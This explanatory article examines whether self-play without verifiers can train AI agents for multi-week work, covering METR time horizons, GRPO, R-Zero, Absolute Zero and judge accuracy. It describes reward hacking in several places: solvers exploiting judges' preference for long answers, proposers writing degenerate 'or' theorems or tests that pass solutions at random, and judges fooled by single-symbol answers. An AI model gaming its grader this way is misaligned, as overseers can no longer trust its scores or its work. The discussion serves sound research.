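# Can self-play without verifiers train AI agents for projects that take weeks?

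## The question and the terms it needs

Self-play trains an artificial intelligence on practice it creates for itself. A chess program, for example, can improve by playing against copies of itself. For a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, self-play means writing tasks, attempting them and learning from the results. The rules of chess determine who won, but most paid work has no such rules. In self-play without verifiers, the model also has to grade its own attempts. Researchers disagree about whether this training can produce agents (models that act through software tools over many steps) that can carry out projects that take weeks.

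A company of thirty people might need a new billing system. It sells some services by subscription and others by the hour, charges tax in two countries, and gives a few old customers discounts that nobody wrote down. A good developer would need about three weeks to question the bookkeeper, build the system, move the old records across and write a manual. A model could practise for such a job by inventing hundreds of companies and building a billing system for each. Software tests could check that an invoice adds up, but not whether the discounts work as the bookkeeper meant or whether the next developer will understand the manual. On a real job, the people who use the system eventually judge these things. An invented company has no such people, so the model must either grade itself on these points or learn nothing about them.

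### What counts as a task of several weeks

The billing system and its manual are together a deliverable, meaning a finished piece of work that goes to someone who will use it. A report or a mathematical proof can also be a deliverable. A deliverable is multi-week if a skilled person would need at least two working weeks, or about 80 hours, to produce it. The billing system takes three weeks, or 120 hours.

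Those hours are the time a person would need for the task, not the time the agent takes. The convention comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. They timed professionals on a set of tasks, most of them in software, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve of the agents' success rate against the human times. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. At 80%, the horizons in their data were roughly five times shorter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also groups the company's internal research tasks by estimated hours of human work.

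An agent's running time is a separate quantity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish the 120-hour billing system in a few days. A task that a person would do in an afternoon is not a multi-week task, even if an agent spends three weeks on it.

The parts of a long task must also depend on one another. By METR's definition, a thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand workers could each do one. The billing system is harder to divide, because a decision in the first week about how to store prices limits how the developer can handle discounts in the third.

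Even with these rules, whether a project takes three weeks depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues in METR's own software as the staff who maintained the code. METR's task lengths reflect people with little prior knowledge of the project, so a developer who has worked beside the bookkeeper for years might need far less than 120 hours. METR's tasks also have clear success criteria that software can score, which the billing project mostly lacks. Long horizons are also hard to measure. In May 2026 METR added a warning that figures above 16 hours, a fifth of the multi-week threshold, were unreliable with the tasks it then used. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities models need for AI research were growing fast and becoming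 harder to measure.

### How a model learns from its own attempts

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, the attempt receives a numerical score called the reward, and training then makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. A rollout for a short maths problem is a page of reasoning and an answer, but for the billing system it would include every file, command and message from the first brief to the handover.

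Many self-play systems use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It has the model attempt one task several times and compares each attempt with the others. In the notation of Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, a rollout with reward r gets an "advantage" of

A = (r − μ) / σ

where μ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. The update raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. A clipping rule limits how far a single update can push the model.

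Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a small task, and two succeed with a reward of 1 while six fail with a reward of 0. The solve rate, the share of rollouts that succeed, is 0.25. The average reward is also 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of roughly +1.73 and each failure roughly −0.58. If all eight had succeeded, or all eight had failed, every reward would equal the average and every advantage would be zero. The model learns nothing from such a group, so self-play depends heavily on finding tasks of the right difficulty.

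The arithmetic also does not correct errors in the rewards. If the scorer gives higher rewards to thicker billing manuals, the thickest manual in the group gets the positive advantage, and the next round of manuals will be thicker.

In self-play, the system must also supply its own tasks. A proposer sets tasks, a solver attempts them and a judge scores the attempts. One model may play all three roles. Published systems also use other names, such as Challenger for the proposer and Generator or Reasoner for the solver. A filter called the task gate usually sits between the proposer and the solver and selects which self-made tasks enter training. It might remove tasks with a solve rate of zero or one, for the reason just given, or tasks that repeat earlier ones.

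In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used one model as both proposer and solver. In one of its three task types, the proposer writes a short program and an input for it. The Python interpreter runs the program and records the output. If the program crashes, the task is dropped. Otherwise the solver sees the program and the input, predicts the output, and earns a reward if its prediction matches the recorded one. No one outside the system writes the questions or answers, but the model doesn't grade itself, because the reward depends on the output from Python.

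### Five sources of reward

Python in that example is a verifier, a check outside the model that decides whether work is correct. Test suites, proof checkers and answer keys are verifiers too. The sources of reward in use form a range, with no sharp line between systems that have a verifier and systems that don't. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, ranks them in four levels, from most to least reliable: formal proof checkers, feedback from running code, judges that have themselves learned to score, and the model's own signals, such as its confidence. For projects like the billing system, a slightly different division is more useful, one that groups all exact checks together and separates out two weaker sources of outside information, a working software environment and a stock of documents.

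| Source of reward | How it could score the billing system | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact checker | Compares each invoice with a known correct total | Cases that no test covers |
| State of a software environment | Shows whether the system installs, takes in a month of orders and creates an invoice for each | Whether the invoices follow the company's real agreements |
| Retrieved documents | Supply published tax rules to compare with the system's rules | Anything nobody wrote down |
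| Judge trained on human preferences | Scores the manual as people would probably score it | Faults that people tend to overlook |
| The model's own agreement or judgment | Rewards the choice that most attempts made, or the version the model rates highest | Mistakes that all the attempts share |

The upper three rungs add grounding, meaning information that enters the loop from outside the model, such as a program's output, a page of tax law or a customer's reply. The amount of grounding varies. An exact checker shows whether an answer is correct, while a document only gives the model something to be right or wrong about. *SPICE*, a self-play system from 2025, belongs on the documents rung because its proposer draws on a large collection of web documents. The paper reports better results than self-play without documents on tests of mathematical and general reasoning.

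A judge trained on human preferences is hard to classify. Nothing outside the loop checks the individual answers it judges, but people's opinions shaped the judge before the loop began. It receives no further human information unless someone supplies it.

Strictly, then, "verifier-free" covers only the lowest rung, where the reward comes from the model's own agreement or judgment, with no outside check on the answers. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) call such rewards intrinsic and divide them into two families: those that reward the model's confidence in what it writes, and those that reward agreement among several attempts. The simplest in the second family is the self-consistency reward, which goes to any attempt whose answer matches the one most attempts give. If six attempts out of eight put an invoice at €412, those six earn the reward,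 whether or not €412 is right.

As He and colleagues point out, voting needs answers that a program can extract and compare, and many general tasks have none. This limits the use of agreement for long projects. A program can find a majority among eight numbers, but not among eight billing systems, each with its own database and manual, because the systems will differ in thousands of ways. Verifier-free training on whole deliverables therefore needs a signal other than a simple vote, such as the model's judgment of its own work or a measure based on its probabilities. In G-Zero, Huang and colleagues use the model's probabilities. They give the model a hint that another copy wrote and measure how much it changes the probability of the answer the model gave without it.

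Even on the lowest rung, the model has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, almost certainly including a good deal about invoices. But it gets no new information about whether the latest answer is correct.

A system's name is a poor guide to which rung it is on. "Zero data" usually means that people supplied no training tasks or answers, but it doesn't specify what does the scoring. Absolute Zero uses Python to check its answers, so it is on the top rung. OPT-Zero, the system in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), learns to set up optimisation problems without expert-annotated data, but its training is grounded in established optimisation software. J-Zero is also described as using zero data, but it starts with a ready-made reward model as its judge. R-Zero scores its solver by majority vote, which puts it on the lowest rung with G-Zero. A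 good result from one of these systems is evidence about the rung that system is on, so a reader who takes "zero" to mean "verifier-free" will attribute some results to the wrong rung.

Different parts of a project can be checked in different ways. Tests might score the billing system's arithmetic while the model judges the manual it wrote. The dispute is about the parts that nothing outside the model checks, which in multi-week work can include the parts the customer cares about most.

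### What proponents, sceptics and the middle view hold

The case for expecting verifier-free self-play to reach multi-week work runs through four premises.

1. A model can set itself tasks at the edge of its ability, where some attempts succeed and others fail. It then never runs out of useful practice. Zhao and colleagues argue that people cannot go on writing enough good tasks, and that human tasks may have little left to teach a system more capable than the people who wrote them.
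2. Judging work is easier than doing it. A reader can notice that an invoice charges tax twice without being able to build a billing system, so a model's verdicts could be good enough to learn from even where its attempts are poor.
3. The judge can improve along with the solver. A fixed judge would eventually stop telling good work from better work, and progress would end there; Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, train the judge inside the loop in the hope of lifting that ceiling.
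4. Skill on shorter work extends to longer work. Planning, testing and recovering from mistakes are much the same on a two-day job as on a three-week one. Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth of time horizons up to 2025 mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, which are habits of this general sort.

If all four conditions hold, computing power can replace human marking, and nobody has to write an answer key for a three-week project. Each condition is necessary. A model with excellent tasks but a bad judge learns to repeat its errors, and a model that meets only the first three conditions gets very good at short jobs but not at projects that take weeks.

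Sceptics, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, expect the chain to break. They argue that any judge only approximates what the customer wants, and that training pushes the solver towards whatever the judge scores highly, including work it scores highly by mistake. The result is reward hacking, in which the solver raises its reward without doing the work the reward was meant to measure. Some supporters of self-play share this worry. Huang and colleagues built G-Zero partly because models trained against a judge learn to exploit its bias towards long, tidily formatted answers.

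On this view, letting the judge learn too does not obviously help. A judge and a solver that come from the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and each round of training can make both more confident in them. Chen and colleagues call this a self-confirming loop. Its sign is training drift, in which the loop's own scores move away from outside grades over successive rounds. An outside grade is a score from a source the loop cannot influence, such as a hidden test or a customer who has never seen the judge's criteria. Without outside grades, it can be impossible to tell whether scores are rising because the solver is improving or because the judge is overrating its work.

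Long projects have a separate problem, run drift, where an agent wanders from its task or builds on its own errors within a single attempt. Two weeks of otherwise careful work can hide a mistaken assumption about discounts made on the second day. Intermediate steps are also hard to reward. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, favour self-play but list reward design for long tasks among its open problems, because design, implementation and testing depend heavily on one another.

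The last step in the sceptic's argument is missing grounding, which means that the model lacks some of the information the billing system needs. For example, the bookkeeper knows which customers get the unwritten discounts, and the model cannot learn their names by practising on invented companies. A proponent can reply that the model only has to learn to ask. The sceptic's answer is that it also has to learn which questions matter and what people do with a system after delivery, and that if it invents both the company and the bookkeeper's replies, it can only practise on its own guesses about these things.

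An intermediate view is that self-made tasks will carry training a long way as long as an environment still checks the work. A model might invent the companies, write the briefs and choose the difficulty, but real software would run each billing system through a year of orders, refunds and price changes. This approach keeps the proponents' first premise but relies much less on the model's own judgment. It also fits the focus of research so far, since Yu and colleagues' survey found self-play studies concentrated in domains where answers can be checked. Chen and colleagues report that systems' demonstrated gains tend to follow the reliability of their reward signal, though they describe this as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law.

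People who hold the middle view still need to explain how much checking is enough. Testing a system on a year of simulated orders will show whether it loses invoices, but may reveal very little about whether the bookkeeper can use it. Chen and colleagues interpret the literature as showing that practical systems don't need to close the loop completely, but nobody has yet established how little outside grounding is enough.

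## How a model sets its own tasks

The proponents' first premise is that a model can keep finding practice at the edge of its ability, and this depends on the proposer. Nearly all the evidence about proposers comes from short maths and code problems. R-Zero is a good system to follow step by step because nothing outside the model checks its answers and later systems keep reusing its rules. *Learning What to Practice* (2026), for example, reuses R-Zero's reward for difficulty and its penalty for repetition.

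### One round of R-Zero

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu et al., 2025) starts with two copies of one language model, a proposer and a solver. The proposer's prompt describes it as an expert who sets maths competition problems. Its instructions are to write one new problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve, and to avoid textbook clichés and famous contest questions. The proposer thinks in a private scratchpad, then writes the question and a final answer.

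R-Zero doesn't use that answer to mark the solver. As Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues point out in *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), there is no reason to trust the proposer's answer over the solver's when both come from the same model. Instead the solver answers the question ten times, and the most common answer stands in for the correct one. If p is the share of attempts that give this answer, the proposer's reward for difficulty is

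1 − |2p − 1|

If all ten attempts agree, p is 1 and the proposer's reward is 0. If five agree, p is 0.5 and the reward is 1, the maximum. If all ten answers differ, each has one vote, so p is 0.1 and the reward is 0.2. The reward is also 0 when p is 0, which can't happen in a vote but can happen when a verifier marks every attempt wrong.

Trivial and impossible tasks earn nothing because the solver can't learn from attempts that all get the same reward. For a competent model, adding up two invoice lines is trivial, and guessing a customer's unwritten discount from no information is impossible. When rewards are 0 or 1 and the solver succeeds with probability p, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.5. Huang and colleagues also show theoretically that the distance between the current solver and the best possible one is at least p(1 − p)/2β², where β is a fixed training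 setting. Because this is only a lower bound, it shows that a task at p = 0.5 leaves the solver something to learn, but not that such a task teaches the most.

The proposer could still get the full reward by writing one good question over and over. R-Zero therefore groups the questions in a batch by how many word sequences they have in common, and lowers each question's reward by its group's fraction of the batch. If 32 questions in a batch of 128 are close copies, each loses 0.25. A question in the wrong format gets a reward of zero.

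After five training steps, the proposer stops training and writes 8,000 candidate questions. The task gate keeps each question on which three to seven of the ten attempts agree. The solver then trains on these questions for 15 steps, treating the majority answers as correct, and the next round begins. After the first round, a model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) had an average maths score 3.7 points higher than when it trained on questions from an untrained proposer.

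In R-Zero, though, p measures agreement among the solver's attempts, and they can disagree for reasons other than difficulty. Suppose a question about refunds doesn't say whether to include tax. If half the attempts include it and half don't, the badly written question earns the full reward. The gate removes questions with very scattered answers, which Huang and colleagues regard as a sign of ambiguity, but an even split between two readings passes. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) makes the related criticism that the rule captures how confused the solver is, not whether the task would improve the skill being trained, which in that case is tool use. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a second reward for questions on which several variants of the solver disagree.

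### How much the difficulty rule matters

In Absolute Zero, Zhao and colleagues mark attempts with Python and give the proposer a reward of 1 − p, where p is the solver's success rate, or 0 if p is 0 or 1. A task that the solver completes one time in ten gets a reward of 0.9 under this rule and 0.2 under R-Zero's, so training pushes the proposer towards tasks that the solver can barely do. Chen and colleagues use the simplest rule, a reward of 1 for any task on which some, but not all, of the attempts agree.

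*SPICE* compares several rules inside one system. The average score was 40.7 with Absolute Zero's rule, 43.6 with R-Zero's and 44.9 with a rule based on the variance of the solver's results. The last two rules favour tasks of medium difficulty.

A software experiment suggests otherwise. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 32 billion parameters to plant bugs in real software and then repair them. Performance hardly changed when they ignored the solve rate and rewarded any bug that passed a set of validity checks. They suspect that the proposer can learn little about what made a bug hard from a single noisy number. With eight attempts, for example, a solver that succeeds at a task one time in twenty will fail every attempt about two times in three, so the task will look impossible.

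One possible explanation for both results is that a poorly targeted rule is worse than no rule. If so, precise control of difficulty matters less than proponents tend to assume, and the validity of the tasks matters more.

### Four proposers compared

The proposers in the four best-known systems of 2025 differ in the input they receive and in how much they must write. In Absolute Zero, the prompt contains a task type, a few of the model's earlier tasks, and an instruction to produce something different. In Self-Questioning Language Models, the prompt gives a topic but no examples. When prompted for three-digit arithmetic, that proposer first generated 563 + 247 − 189, and by the twentieth training step it was generating 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111.

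In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025), the proposer has to do much more, because the tasks involve using tools over as many as 15 steps. It first explores the environment, for example by looking up orders in a shop's database. It then writes an instruction, a program that checks whether an attempt succeeded, an example solution and three examples of failure. A task enters training only if the program accepts the solution and rejects all three failures. The proposer is not trained, so it gets no reward based on solve rate.

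| System | Model size (parameters) | Main result | Source of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | 3, 7 and 14 billion | Average over maths and coding up 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points | Exact checker: Python |
| R-Zero | 4 billion in the main experiments, up to 8 billion | Maths average from 42.6 to 49.1 with the 4-billion model | The model's own agreement |
| Self-Questioning Language Models | 3 billion | Multiplication from 79% to 95%, linear equations from 44% to 60%, programming from 32% to 39% | The model's own agreement in maths; tests it wrote itself in programming |
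| Self-Challenging agents | 8 billion | Tool-use tasks from 12.0% to 23.5% | State of a software environment, read by checks the model wrote |

R-Zero, which trains on majority votes, provides the best evidence here for training without a verifier. Huang and colleagues compared it with Absolute Zero, which uses Python to check answers, on the same 4-billion-parameter model. R-Zero reached a maths average of 49.1, above Absolute Zero's 46.4. The comparison isn't quite fair, because R-Zero practised maths and Absolute Zero practised code. On general reasoning, a different 3-billion-parameter model scored higher with Absolute Zero (16.0) than with R-Zero (11.1). Still, over three rounds, training on majority votes was not clearly worse than training on checked answers.

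The gains in Self-Questioning Language Models call for more caution. Chen and colleagues also ran a version that rewarded only the format of the answers, and it raised the score on linear equations from 44% to 55%. Most of the full method's improvement to 60% may therefore have come from learning how to present an answer. On multiplication, rewarding format alone raised the score only from 79% to 83%, and most of the gain depended on the vote.

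The Self-Challenging result shows how much code checks can add. PAE, an earlier method that also has the model invent its own tasks but lacks these checks, raised the same model's success rate only from 12.0% to 12.9%. The gains from Self-Challenging were uneven. Success rose from 16% to 45% at web browsing, from 9% to 13% at customer service for a simulated shop, and from 2.5% to 4.2% at customer service for a simulated airline. Customer service is the closest of these to the billing project, because the agent has to learn from someone else what they want.

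Tests that the model writes for itself are hard to place on the ladder of reward sources, because a computer runs them, which rules out some mistakes, but the model decides what counts as success. *VerifierBench* (2026) measures how well agents write such tests. An agent writes a checking program and may test it on its own solutions, and the benchmark then runs the program on hidden cases. Until then, the agent, like a self-play proposer, has only its own trials as evidence that the checker is right.

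### How proposers go wrong

R-Zero's improvement didn't last. The 4-billion-parameter model peaked after three rounds and then got worse, and a 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after one. When Huang and colleagues had one model play both roles, even the 4-billion version peaked after the first round. Part of the trouble was that the majority answers, which served as the answer key, matched those of GPT-4o, a stronger model from OpenAI, less often as the questions got harder. The share that matched fell from 79% to 63% in three rounds. But wrong answers alone don't explain the pattern, because the smallest model began to decline while about 71% of its majority answers were still right, and the 4-billion model kept improving until fewer than half were.

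Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, found that repetitive questions were another cause. R-Zero compares each question only with others in the same batch, so a proposer can reuse last round's questions without penalty. The share of R-Zero's new questions that GPT-4o judged equivalent to earlier ones rose from 71% to 84% over the measurements, while R-Zero's own penalty for repetition fell. Many of the remaining questions looked new but required the same skill. For example, a puzzle about chickens and rabbits and one about cars and wheels share few words, yet the same pair of equations solves both.

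Their remedy is to give the proposer a memory of all earlier rounds and to compare questions by method of solution instead of wording. A separate coding model turns each question into a short program with neutral variable names, so the questions about chickens and cars become nearly identical programs. The proposer loses reward if the new program is too similar to any single earlier one or, on average, to the whole collection. The solver also revisits old questions, which make up 30% of its training set.

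With the 4-billion-parameter model, R-Zero fell from 49.1 in round three to 42.9 in round five, almost back to where it began, while R-Diverse rose from 50.7 to 52.6. R-Diverse's changes therefore kept the model improving for at least two more rounds. Because R-Diverse still uses majority votes as its answer key, the result suggests that repetitive questions caused a good part of R-Zero's decline. The gains from the extra rounds were mostly in maths, though. Between rounds three and five, the model slipped slightly on two of three general reasoning tests and gained a third of a point on the other. By GPT-4o's count, more than half of R-Diverse's questions were still repeats.

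Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, gives the wider problem its name. In curriculum collapse, the proposer settles on a few familiar kinds of question that reliably earn a high reward, and the solver never practises anything else. Mishra's system, Prism, sorts about 12,500 existing maths problems into 128 clusters by meaning and counts how often the proposer visits each one. The reward for a question is

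g(p) × (1 + 5e^(−n/m))

where g(p) is the reward for difficulty, n is the recent count for the question's cluster and m is the average count over all clusters. A question in an unvisited cluster earns six times its basic reward, one in a cluster of average popularity about 2.8 times, and one in a cluster with three times the average count about 1.25 times. Since the terms multiply, an impossible question earns nothing however unusual it is. Prism also makes each round's proposer from the latest solver, so that habits don't build up in the proposer from one round to the next.

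Prism came first on six of seven maths tests against five other self-play systems, and beat R-Zero by 4.0 points on one and 3.7 on another. These figures measure accuracy, so they can't be converted into a number of extra rounds of self-play. Prism's map of maths comes from a collection of problems compiled by people, as Mishra acknowledges. Nobody has such a map for the projects a business might need.

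A proposer can also exploit its reward. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran self-play for some 200 rounds, far longer than most, on theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Their proposer takes a target theorem that the solver can't yet prove and writes a simpler, related one as a stepping stone. When the solve rate was its main reward, the proposer eventually learned to write convoluted theorems whose conclusions joined many alternatives with "or". More than 80% of its theorems came to take this form, compared with under 10% of the targets, and their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the normal length. These theorems were about as hard as the reward required, but they didn't help the solver prove the targets.

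To fix this, the system uses a frozen copy of the original model in a third role, the Guide. The Guide scores each new theorem for clarity and relevance to the target, and this score multiplies the reward for difficulty. With the Guide, the theorems kept a normal length and form until the end of the run. Within 80 rounds, the system had proved more of the targets than the estimated maximum for ordinary reinforcement learning. After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more targets than a 671-billion-parameter version of the same model could prove with four attempts at each.

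But most of that success seems to have come from the unsolved theorems. Bailey and colleagues estimate that the system would eventually solve 67.1% of the targets with the Guide and 65.5% without it, and they treat differences below 1.1 points with caution. When they removed both the Guide and the link to unsolved theorems, training with self-play did no better than training without it. The Guide also needed help from the researchers, who read the output of a long trial run, noted what was wrong with the theorems and rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalize those faults. They expect a frozen Guide won't be enough for the hardest problems.

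Wei and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the game itself. In chess, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a player can keep winning only by playing well. But a proposer can get the best possible reward while the solver learns nothing. If it controls the tests, it can write one that passes solutions at random, at the rate that maximises its reward. Banning randomness wouldn't prevent this, because the test could compute a number from the text of the solver's program and use it to decide whether the program passes. In a less extreme case, the proposer could set only long multiplication problems and add digits whenever the solver improves.

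These strategies are theoretical. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, the most common fault was that a proposer with no detailed guidance planted trivial one-line bugs. But the argument weakens the analogy with chess, which proponents of self-play often cite. Wei and colleagues recommend limiting the proposer's training so that it never finds its best strategy, and basing its tasks on a large, varied collection of real software. Limiting the training is hard to reconcile with the hope that more computing power will always bring more progress.

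### When the task takes weeks

Estimating p for the billing system would take far too much work. Ten attempts amount to 1,200 hours of skilled human work, though an agent might finish them faster, and they yield only a rough estimate for one task. At that rate, R-Zero's pool of 8,000 candidates would need 9.6 million hours. Making fewer attempts would make the estimate useless for the hardest tasks, where it matters most. The solver would have to fail a task 59 times in a row before we could be 95% sure that its success rate is below one in twenty. Each attempt must also be judged a success or a failure, and a simple vote can't do that for whole billing systems.

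Estimating p from the parts of a project would take less compute. Suppose a project has 30 steps, all of which must go right, and that they succeed or fail independently. If the solver succeeds at each step 98% of the time, p is about 0.55 and R-Zero's reward is 0.91, close to its maximum. At 95% per step, p is about 0.21 and the reward is 0.43. A small error in measuring the steps therefore produces a large error in p. The steps of a real project also aren't independent, so several are likely to fail together.

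Wei and colleagues also describe another way the proposer can cheat using the same arithmetic. It can chain tasks of moderate difficulty and adjust the length of the chain until p is right. If the solver completes each of four unrelated tasks 84% of the time, it completes the whole bundle about half the time. By METR's definition the bundle is still four short tasks, although it looks like a longer project. Practising it would teach the solver nothing about working with the consequences of an early decision.

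Even a perfect estimate of p would not show whether a brief makes sense. Zhou and colleagues required an example solution because they expected their proposer to set some infeasible or ambiguous tasks, even at 15 steps. For the billing system, an example solution would take three weeks of work. A proposer that has never finished such a project could easily write a brief that requires two contradictory tax treatments, or that omits what happens when a customer cancels mid-month. If every attempt failed, that would not show whether the brief was impossible or just hard.

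Starting from finished work avoids part of this problem. Wei and colleagues' proposer deletes or reverts code in a working program and asks the solver to restore what is missing, so a solution exists even if the model has never produced one. Deleting whole modules of real billing software could extend the method to longer projects. Bailey and colleagues' stepping stones suggest another approach, in which people supply real projects that the solver can't yet complete and the proposer only has to invent easier related ones. Both methods start from human work, so they are closer to the middle view than to self-play from nothing.

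Bailey and colleagues note that outside formal maths, the proposer would also have to supply the setting and the reward. For a billing project, it would have to invent a company, its records, its bookkeeper and some way of judging the result. Bailey and colleagues are still hopeful, because people often learn from problems they set themselves even when they can check the answers only imperfectly. Wei and colleagues are more doubtful about communication. They gave their solver tests instead of written descriptions of each bug because they had no reliable automatic way to judge free text, and they think extended self-play is unlikely to improve a model's communication with people unless training continues to include people's own language. A three-week project usually begins with a conversation or a page of prose, and the proposer would have to learn to write that page well without feedback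 from a reader on whether it was clear.

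## How a model grades work that has no answer key

After a proposer sets a task, the loop needs a score for each attempt. Without an outside check, that score can come from a vote among the attempts, the model's rating of its own work, a marking scheme the model writes for the task, or a separately trained judge. Voting works when the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. The other methods depend on the proponents' second premise, that judging work is easier than doing it.

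### Voting on answers and on verdicts

The self-consistency reward needs no judge at all. If the solver makes G attempts at a task and attempt i ends in the answer aᵢ, the reward for that attempt is

rᵢ = 1 if aᵢ = m, and 0 otherwise

where m is the most common answer among the G attempts. Suppose the solver gets an invoice total right 40% of the time, and no single wrong total turns up more than 10% of the time. In a large enough vote the right total will almost always win, and the reward will match what an answer key would have given. But if 45% of the attempts add tax twice and reach the same wrong total, the vote rewards that mistake, and training makes it more common.

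*SPELL* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) takes the vote on verdicts rather than answers, so the answers don't have to be comparable with each other. It trains one model in three roles to answer questions about long documents. As questioner, the model reads some of the documents and writes a question with a reference answer. As responder, it answers the question using those documents and others added as distractors. As judge, it compares each response with the reference answer eight times, and the response passes if more than half of the verdicts are favourable. A response also passes if a simple text search finds the reference answer in it, so the vote mainly helps with correct answers that are worded differently, such as "four hundred and twelve euros" for "€412".

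The judging role is also trained, with its own self-consistency reward, which gives a verdict 1 if it matches the majority of verdicts on the same response. Training keeps the cases where that majority agrees with the text search but only a sample of those where the two conflict, so a mechanical check has some influence on what the judge learns.

Yang and colleagues tested twelve models on six long-document benchmarks. The average score rose by 13.9 points for a base model with 7 billion parameters and by 2.0 points for a much stronger reasoning model. Ordinary reinforcement learning on questions written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger model, helped the base model equally but did not improve the reasoning model. These are good results for reading long documents, but the answers are short and the judge only has to decide whether two of them mean the same thing. If the questioner misreads a contract,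 the judge grades answers against that misreading.

### Is judging easier than doing?

A billing system has no reference answer to compare with, so the model has to rate the work directly. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried several methods. They asked the model whether an answer was correct and used the probability it gave to the word "Correct", asked it to reason and then give a mark, and ran knockout tournaments in which it chose the better of two answers. On a scale of 1 to 10, every model gave 10 most often. Such generous marks can still be useful if right answers get higher marks than wrong ones.

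Song and colleagues measure this with the generation–verification gap. For a solver f and a judge g,

gap(f, g) = J(f filtered by g) − J(f)

where J(f) is the average true quality of the solver's answers and J(f filtered by g) is the average true quality of those the judge keeps. In self-grading, f and g are the same model. If the gap is positive, the model can improve by training on the answers that it keeps.

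Suppose a solver is right 40% of the time, and a judge accepts 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 32 of the 40 right ones and 18 of the 60 wrong ones. The accepted answers are therefore 64% right, which is 24 points above the solver's own accuracy. If the judge instead accepts 70% of the wrong answers, it accepts 42 of them along with the same 32 right ones. Only 43% of the accepted answers are then right, and that 3-point gap leaves the solver almost nothing to learn from.

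Accepting wrong answers harms a filter more than rejecting right ones. If the first judge accepted every right answer instead of 80%, 69% of the answers it accepted would be right. If it instead accepted only 15% of wrong answers, half its current rate, 78% would be right. A strict judge is therefore better for filtering than a generous one, as long as discarded work is easy to replace. School maths answers are, but discarding a good billing system wastes the equivalent of 120 hours of skilled work.

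Measured error rates on short tasks are often close to the favourable case. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on errors in reward signals, cites a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on a set of maths problems. It also cites a specialised maths judge that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones, though the wrong answers in that test were artificially corrupted. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) reports that 92 of 229 attempts by agents at retail tasks were correct, almost exactly the 40% in the example. An automatic check at the end rejected 16 of the 92 correct attempts and 83 of the 137 incorrect ones.

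| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right, if the solver is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful judge in the example | 80% | 30% | 64% |
| Weak judge in the example | 80% | 70% | 43% |
| Language model on maths problems | 84% | 34% | 62% |
| Specialised maths judge | 61% | 2% | 95% |
| Final check on retail tasks | 83% | 39% | 58% |

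These rates can change once a solver learns which answers the judge accepts. *Checking the Checkers* reports that one large open model accepted attempts consisting of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase 80.6% of the time on average, compared with 6.0% for OpenAI's o1.

Whether judging is easier than solving also depends on the task. Song and colleagues tested models on small Sudoku puzzles, which are much easier to check than to solve. Filtering helped only the largest models. A 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering raised that by 17 points, while the 7-billion version gained nothing. On factual trivia, filtering added less than one point at every size, even though the largest model answered 41% of the questions correctly. Song and colleagues' explanation is that a model either knows a fact or doesn't, so checking its answer adds little.

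More recent work complicates that explanation. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to eight open models and tested them throughout training. The models could recognise a fact as true before they could produce it, so for a time judging was easier. The gap usually closed with more training, and a model that had seen too little about a fact could do neither. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed the same pattern with old share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers.

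Davidson and colleagues also found that when they replaced a fact with a new version, the models produced the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. In work like the billing system, a model could therefore write an invoice with this year's tax rate and, as judge, also approve one with last year's.

The gap also depends on the relative strength of solver and judge. Song and colleagues paired models of different sizes and found that a stronger judge widened the gap, while a stronger solver narrowed it because its mistakes were harder to notice. When they trained models repeatedly on their own filtered answers, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The improved model did the judging each time, so using the latest model as judge is evidently not enough to maintain the gap.

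### Model judges on long and expert work

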